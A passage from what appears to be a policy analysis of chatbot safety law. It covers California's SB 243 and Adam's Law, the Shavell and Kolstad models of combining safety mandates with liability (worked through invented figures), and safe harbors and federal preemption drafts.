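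An auditor could easily accept a poor test. Every chatbot in Nepal and colleagues' study would pass a test that counts any crisis referral as a success, while a test based on *DistressBench* would find many failures. In *IatroBench*, the Google model scored answers under instructions that allowed only a low omission score if an answer offered the user at least one workable option. It gave zero to 86.6% of the answers in which the stricter scoring had found an omission. Two physicians using the same instructions mostly agreed with it, so a more qualified auditor wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. The law sets no minimum score for companies' tests.

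Companies could run much better tests than any described here. Suppose a one-tap call button would raise the share of suicidal users who contact a crisis line from 33% to 36%. A company would need about 3,900 users with the button and 3,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1.35 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week, about 8,000 do so in an average hour, enough for both groups. The test would measure whether users act on the referral, and both groups would still get the crisis number. Finding out whether the button prevented deaths would take far more people.

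A start-up with 20,000 weekly users couldn't do this, because at the same rate about 30 of them would show such signs each week and the test would take around five years. For small companies, a fixed rule based on a larger company's results makes more sense, but only if those results are public. Adam's Law keeps the full audit reports confidential, so a start-up may never learn which safeguards failed elsewhere.

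## How rules and lawsuits should fit together

Lawmakers who are unsure which guardrails work can require the few they trust and leave companies liable for the harm that remains. Many dangerous industries already work this way. American drug makers, for example, must test a medicine before they sell it, and patients can sue if it injures them.

Economists long treated rules and lawsuits as substitutes and usually recommended whichever was cheaper to run. Shavell (1984) showed in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* why using both is often better.

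### A legal minimum with liability above it

A uniform mandate is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability adapts to each company's risk, but it is too weak when companies pay for only part of the harm. When both apply, each company takes the care the mandate requires or the care it would choose to limit the damages it might owe, whichever is higher.

Suppose three companies make chatbots and face strict liability. Using invented figures, say a basic package of guardrails costs each of them $10 million a year, and an advanced package costs another $10 million.

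| Main use of the chatbot | Share of harm borne | Harm the basic package prevents | Further harm the advanced package prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5% | $20 million | $4 million |
| General questions | 20% | $40 million | $8 million |
| Companionship | 50% | $100 million | $30 million |

The basic package is worth its cost at all three companies, but the advanced package is worth its cost only at the companion company. With liability alone, the basic package would save the coding company $1 million in damages and the general company $8 million, so neither would install it. The companion company would save $50 million in damages with the basic package and another $15 million with the advanced one, so it would install both.

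| Rule | What the companies install | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Companion company installs both packages, the others nothing | $110 million |
| Basic package mandatory, no liability | All install the basic package | $130 million |
| Both packages mandatory, no liability | All install both | $142 million |
| Basic package mandatory, with liability | All install the basic package, and the companion company adds the advanced one | $150 million |

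The mandate binds the two companies that liability fails to deter, and liability leads the third to do more than the mandate requires. When companies can be sued, the regulator should require only the basic package. Without lawsuits, it should require both packages, because the $20 million gain at the companion company outweighs the $8 million wasted at the other two.

Shavell proves that the best minimum standard is lower with lawsuits than without them, as long as liability still pushes some companies above the stricter standard that would be best without lawsuits. If the companion company bore 30% of the harm instead of 50%, the advanced package would save it only $9 million, so the company wouldn't install it. The regulator should then require both packages, and lawsuits would add nothing to safety.

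In Shavell's numerical example, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and without lawsuits the best rule requires everyone to spend at least $86.12 on care. If victims sue 90% of the time and each party has $80,000 in assets, the best minimum falls to $70, which affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If victims sue half the time and each party has $60,000, the best minimum is $86.12 again. If they sued only 5% of the time, the same formulas imply that even the most dangerous party would spend only about $62 without a required minimum. For diffuse harms that rarely lead to payment, a regulator should therefore set the minimum as if lawsuits didn't exist.

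The three-company example also assumes that the most dangerous company bears the largest share of harm. But a companion start-up with few assets might bear 5% and a wealthy coding company 50%. Swapping those two shares would cut the gain from the combination to $130 million, and requiring both packages would again be better.

Deaths are another reason to combine liability and regulation, because damages can't fully compensate a person who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers activities in which potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk, as chatbot users can. It finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial, and that the best policy may add regulation.

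### When companies can't predict what courts will require

Shavell's argument depends on companies escaping some damages. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a different reason for using rules and lawsuits together, which applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay. Under negligence law, a company must choose its guardrails before it knows how much care a court will demand.

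Taking more care reduces the harm a company may have to pay for and makes a court less likely to find it careless. The first effect is too weak, because the company ignores harm in cases it expects to win. The second can lead the company to take too much care, because a small extra precaution might save it from paying for any of the harm.

To see both effects, suppose all three companies now sell the companion chatbot but still bear 5%, 20% and 50% of the harm when they lose in court. The chatbot causes $200 million of harm a year with no guardrails, $100 million with the basic package, and $70 million with the basic and advanced packages. An experimental third package would cost another $10 million and prevent $5 million of harm, so no company should install it. Out of every five courts, two would require no guardrails, two would require both the basic and advanced packages, and one would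 require all three.

The 20% company would pay $10 million for the basic package. Three in five courts would still find it careless and make it pay $20 million (20% of $100 million), so its expected damages are $12 million and its total cost is $22 million. Adding the advanced package would bring the total to $22.8 million, so it buys only the basic one.

Suppose a regulator requires the basic package, and no court will then demand less than that. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a company will drop the two lenient courts from its calculation and keep the other three in the same proportions. With only the basic package, the 20% company would now lose every time, at a total cost of $30 million. With both packages, it would expect to pay about $24.7 million, so it adds the advanced one.

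| Share of harm borne when a company loses | Guardrails without a mandate | Guardrails if the basic package is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Basic |
| 20% | Basic | Basic and advanced |
| 50% | Basic and advanced | All three |

The mandate improves the first two companies' choices but makes the third buy a package that costs more than it is worth. Kolstad and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a general model, where a minimum standard always increases care, which helps if companies were doing too little and hurts if they were doing too much. Companies tend to do too little when they are very unsure what courts will demand, and too much when they are only slightly unsure. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added a premise to complete the proof.

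Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty. Chatbots are another example, since no jury had decided any of the coordinated ChatGPT cases by December 2026. A modest mandate is therefore more likely to help now than after courts have settled what reasonable care means.

The result depends on how the mandate changes companies' expectations, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge. If the two lenient courts adopted the regulator's minimum as their own standard, the mandate would improve only the 5% company, because the 20% and 50% companies would have no reason to change.

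### When following the rules protects a company

If compliance is a complete defense, a company that follows every rule owes nothing when its product hurts someone. In the first example, the companion company would then drop the advanced package once it had installed the mandatory basic one, and the gain to society would fall from $150 million to $130 million. A regulator that knew this would require more from every company.

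More often, courts treat compliance only as evidence of reasonable care, so a plaintiff can still show that the company should have done more. This suits a low minimum standard, where the regulator expects lawsuits to make dangerous companies take more care than the standard requires. But a company can't know how much weight a jury will give its compliance, so some of the uncertainty in Kolstad and colleagues' model remains.

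Under strict liability in the economists' sense, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it followed the rules, so it keeps looking for worthwhile guardrails. It still has to obey the rules to avoid fines.

In American law, whether complying with safety regulation protects a company from lawsuits depends on the product. Under the 1966 federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a safety standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability at common law, as De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci note in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*. Common law is the body of general rules, including negligence, that judges have developed through their decisions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency's full approval of a medical device blocks most state-law suits over the device's safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning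 label that the same agency had approved.

A complete defense makes more sense when the agency has examined the particular product and its evidence in detail. California's chatbot laws don't involve this kind of approval. SB 243 doesn't set a success rate for a company's crisis protocol, so proof that a protocol exists is little evidence that it works.

Breaking a rule usually counts for more in court than following one. California courts presume that a company was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person, though the company can try to rebut this. The presumption gives companies a strong reason to meet the legal minimum and saves plaintiffs from arguing about what reasonable care required. Plaintiffs must still prove causation, which may be harder. A family could show that a chatbot never gave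 their son a crisis number and still lose if the jury thinks he would have ignored it.

### Two private rights of action in California

A legislature can also let injured people sue directly over a breach of a statute by giving them a private right of action. California's two chatbot laws, SB 243 and Adam's Law, do this in different ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026) summarises SB 243, and GovBuddy has the final text of Adam's Law.

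| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | An injured child, or a parent or guardian acting for the child |
| Which duties | All of the law's duties | Crisis protocol, reminders and other safeguards, default settings, AI notices, and limits on harmful output |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages only |
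| Threshold | An actual injury | Financial harm above $1,000, or serious emotional distress if the harm is emotional |
| Legal fees | Company pays a successful plaintiff's reasonable fees | Same |

The $1,000 minimum in SB 243 matters most for injuries otherwise too small to justify a lawsuit. If 175,000 users each proved one violation and an injury from it, the company would owe $175 million, the amount it saves in the worked example by leaving out its guardrail. Adam's Law has no minimum award, so it gives a mildly harmed child little reason to sue.

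Neither law changes much for a family that has lost a child, because the family could already claim large damages under general law, but lawyers might be more willing to take the case. In the earlier example, a law firm with a 25% chance of winning needed potential damages of $6 million to break even. If the court awarded the firm $500,000 in fees after a win, on top of its third of the damages, it would need $4.5 million. That is still far more than the $600,000 claimed by the person who lost a job after a psychotic episode.

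Under Adam's Law, only public prosecutors can sue over age checks, risk assessments, audits and the sale of children's data. This division is sensible because a child would struggle to show that a missing risk assessment caused an injury, while an official can ask to see the assessment. But if prosecutors are busy with other cases, nobody outside government can enforce these duties. The law also prevents private plaintiffs from using a violation to sue under California's unfair competition law.

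SB 243 and Adam's Law will overlap from July 2027, when most of the duties in Adam's Law begin. Adam's Law adds to companies' other legal duties without replacing them. If a chatbot's crisis protocol fails a suicidal child, the family may be able to sue under both laws and under general negligence or product liability law. Adults will still have only SB 243 and general law.

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to this overlap before the bill passed. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 1119, it complained of three routes to enforcement, "two of them private, with no consolidation or offset mechanism". It also pointed to duplicate crisis protocols and differing standards for reminders and definitions of sexual content.

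The final law removed much of this conflict. It repeals SB 243's reminders and sexual-content rule for known minors, and drops the punitive damages that the earlier version allowed in private suits. Both laws still require a crisis protocol, but a company can probably write one that satisfies both. Courts also generally don't let a plaintiff collect twice for the same loss. TechNet's stronger point was that the legislature added new duties before anyone could know whether the old ones worked.

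Private suits also make the exact wording of a duty more important. SB 300 proposed replacing SB 243's duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit output with a duty to prevent it. TechNet and two other industry groups argued that this would create "a de facto strict liability regime", because a single failure could lead to a lawsuit however careful the company had been. The committee replied that, if so, there were significant questions about whether the products were safe for minors.

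A strict duty would make companies pay for failures that reasonable care can't prevent, as strict liability is meant to. But it would also treat a company as a lawbreaker for one failure in ten million conversations, and may lead it to block harmless conversations about sex education.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares three ways of dealing with harm from AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, and suggests combining them. The stick is liability. The carrot is a safe harbor, which gives companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. The net is a fund that compensates victims without anyone having to prove fault.

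The main argument for a safe harbor is that it keeps a company's study of its product's dangers from becoming evidence against it. The company can then share the study with an auditor, who may find a problem before anyone gets hurt.

Whether a company accepts the offer depends on how much liability it faces. Suppose the three makers of the companion chatbot face strict liability, and any company with both the basic and advanced packages can get full immunity. The audit itself costs nothing.

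| Share of harm borne | Guardrails and total cost without the safe harbor | Guardrails and total cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None, $10 million | None, $10 million |
| 20% | Basic, $30 million | Basic and advanced, $20 million |
| 50% | Basic and advanced, $55 million | Basic and advanced, $20 million |

The 5% company declines because the guardrails would cost more than the damages it now pays. The 20% company accepts and becomes safer. The 50% company also accepts, but it already had both packages, so the public gets no added safety and the company's victims lose $35 million a year in compensation. The company also loses its reason to develop better guardrails.

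A safe harbor therefore works best for companies under moderate legal pressure. It can't replace a mandate for judgment-proof companies or for harms that rarely reach court, because immunity is worth little to a company that is unlikely to be sued. A safe harbor also depends on the quality of the audit. If an auditor counted any crisis referral as a success, almost every major chatbot would qualify for immunity.

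Legislators could offer a smaller reward, such as protection from punitive damages only. Companies would still owe compensation for the harm they caused, so they would keep some reason to improve. But fewer would volunteer, especially in states where courts rarely award punitive damages.

### Federal proposals to displace state law

Congress can displace state law with federal law, which is called preemption. Preemption can remove state rules written for AI, lawsuits under general law, or both. In the first three-company example, a basic mandate and liability together were worth $150 million a year. Removing the mandate would reduce this to $110 million, removing liability would reduce it to $130 million, and removing both would reduce it to zero.

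None of the following proposals had become law by early December 2026, and most were still drafts.

| Proposal | State rules on AI | Lawsuits under general law |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Displaces rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and most rules on digital replicas | Keeps them and adds new federal claims |
| House draft, June 2026 | Displaces rules on developing AI models for three years, but keeps rules on deployment and use | Keeps them, including product liability |
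| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Not yet public |
| House Democratic draft, October 2026 | Unclear | Makes suits against developers easier |

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would displace any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives as examples a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking. The draft would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with national requirements, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

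California's and New York's chatbot laws would probably survive, because they apply to products that companies offer to the public. But the boundary between regulating a product and regulating its development isn't clear, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls it an important open question. Companies reduce flattery largely by training their models differently, so one could argue that a limit on flattery regulates development. A state could answer that its law regulates only how the finished chatbot treats a child, not how the company trains the model.

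In return for displacing state laws, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The developers would also have to report safety incidents and pay licensed private organisations to assess their safeguards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day.

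Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that published Haykel's report, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor on AI rules into a ceiling. Shavell's model supports part of this criticism. Lawsuits deter catastrophes poorly because no company could pay for the damage, so keeping lawsuits doesn't make up for a weak federal standard. If that standard proved too low, states couldn't set a higher one for three years. The opposite objection is that a standard might be too strict. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House has been skeptical of imposing strict requirements on companies.

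In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators hadn't published a text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the plan. Depending on the bill's wording, a federal duty of care could help victims by letting them sue over a breach, or hurt them by replacing the duty that companies already have under state negligence law.

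The October draft is mainly about lawsuits. The draft would make it easier for people harmed by emerging AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the same day. Together, the plans resemble Shavell's combination, with required safeguards against catastrophes and stronger liability for harms that leave someone able to sue.

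Children's use of chatbots is a separate dispute. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to check ages. Blackburn's draft contains a similar ban and, according to Barnes & Thornburg, expressly lets states protect minors more strongly. California could then keep its crisis protocol and time limits for any chatbot that children may still use. If Congress made a national ban the only permitted rule, children who got past the age check could lose those state protections. If general law survived, a ban could help their families in court, because a company that let a child in would have broken a clear rule.

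Blackburn's draft would also add federal claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, much like the AI LEAD Act. It would preserve generally applicable law, including common law. The June draft has a similar clause for common-law remedies, but some lawsuits can still be blocked despite such clauses.

Under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit claiming that a 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of protection, and the Court held that a state rule requiring airbags would conflict with that policy. An AI company could make the same argument if a federal rule let it choose between, for example, alerting a parent and connecting a child to a crisis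 line. If the company chose the crisis line and the child died, the family might be unable to sue over the failure to alert them.
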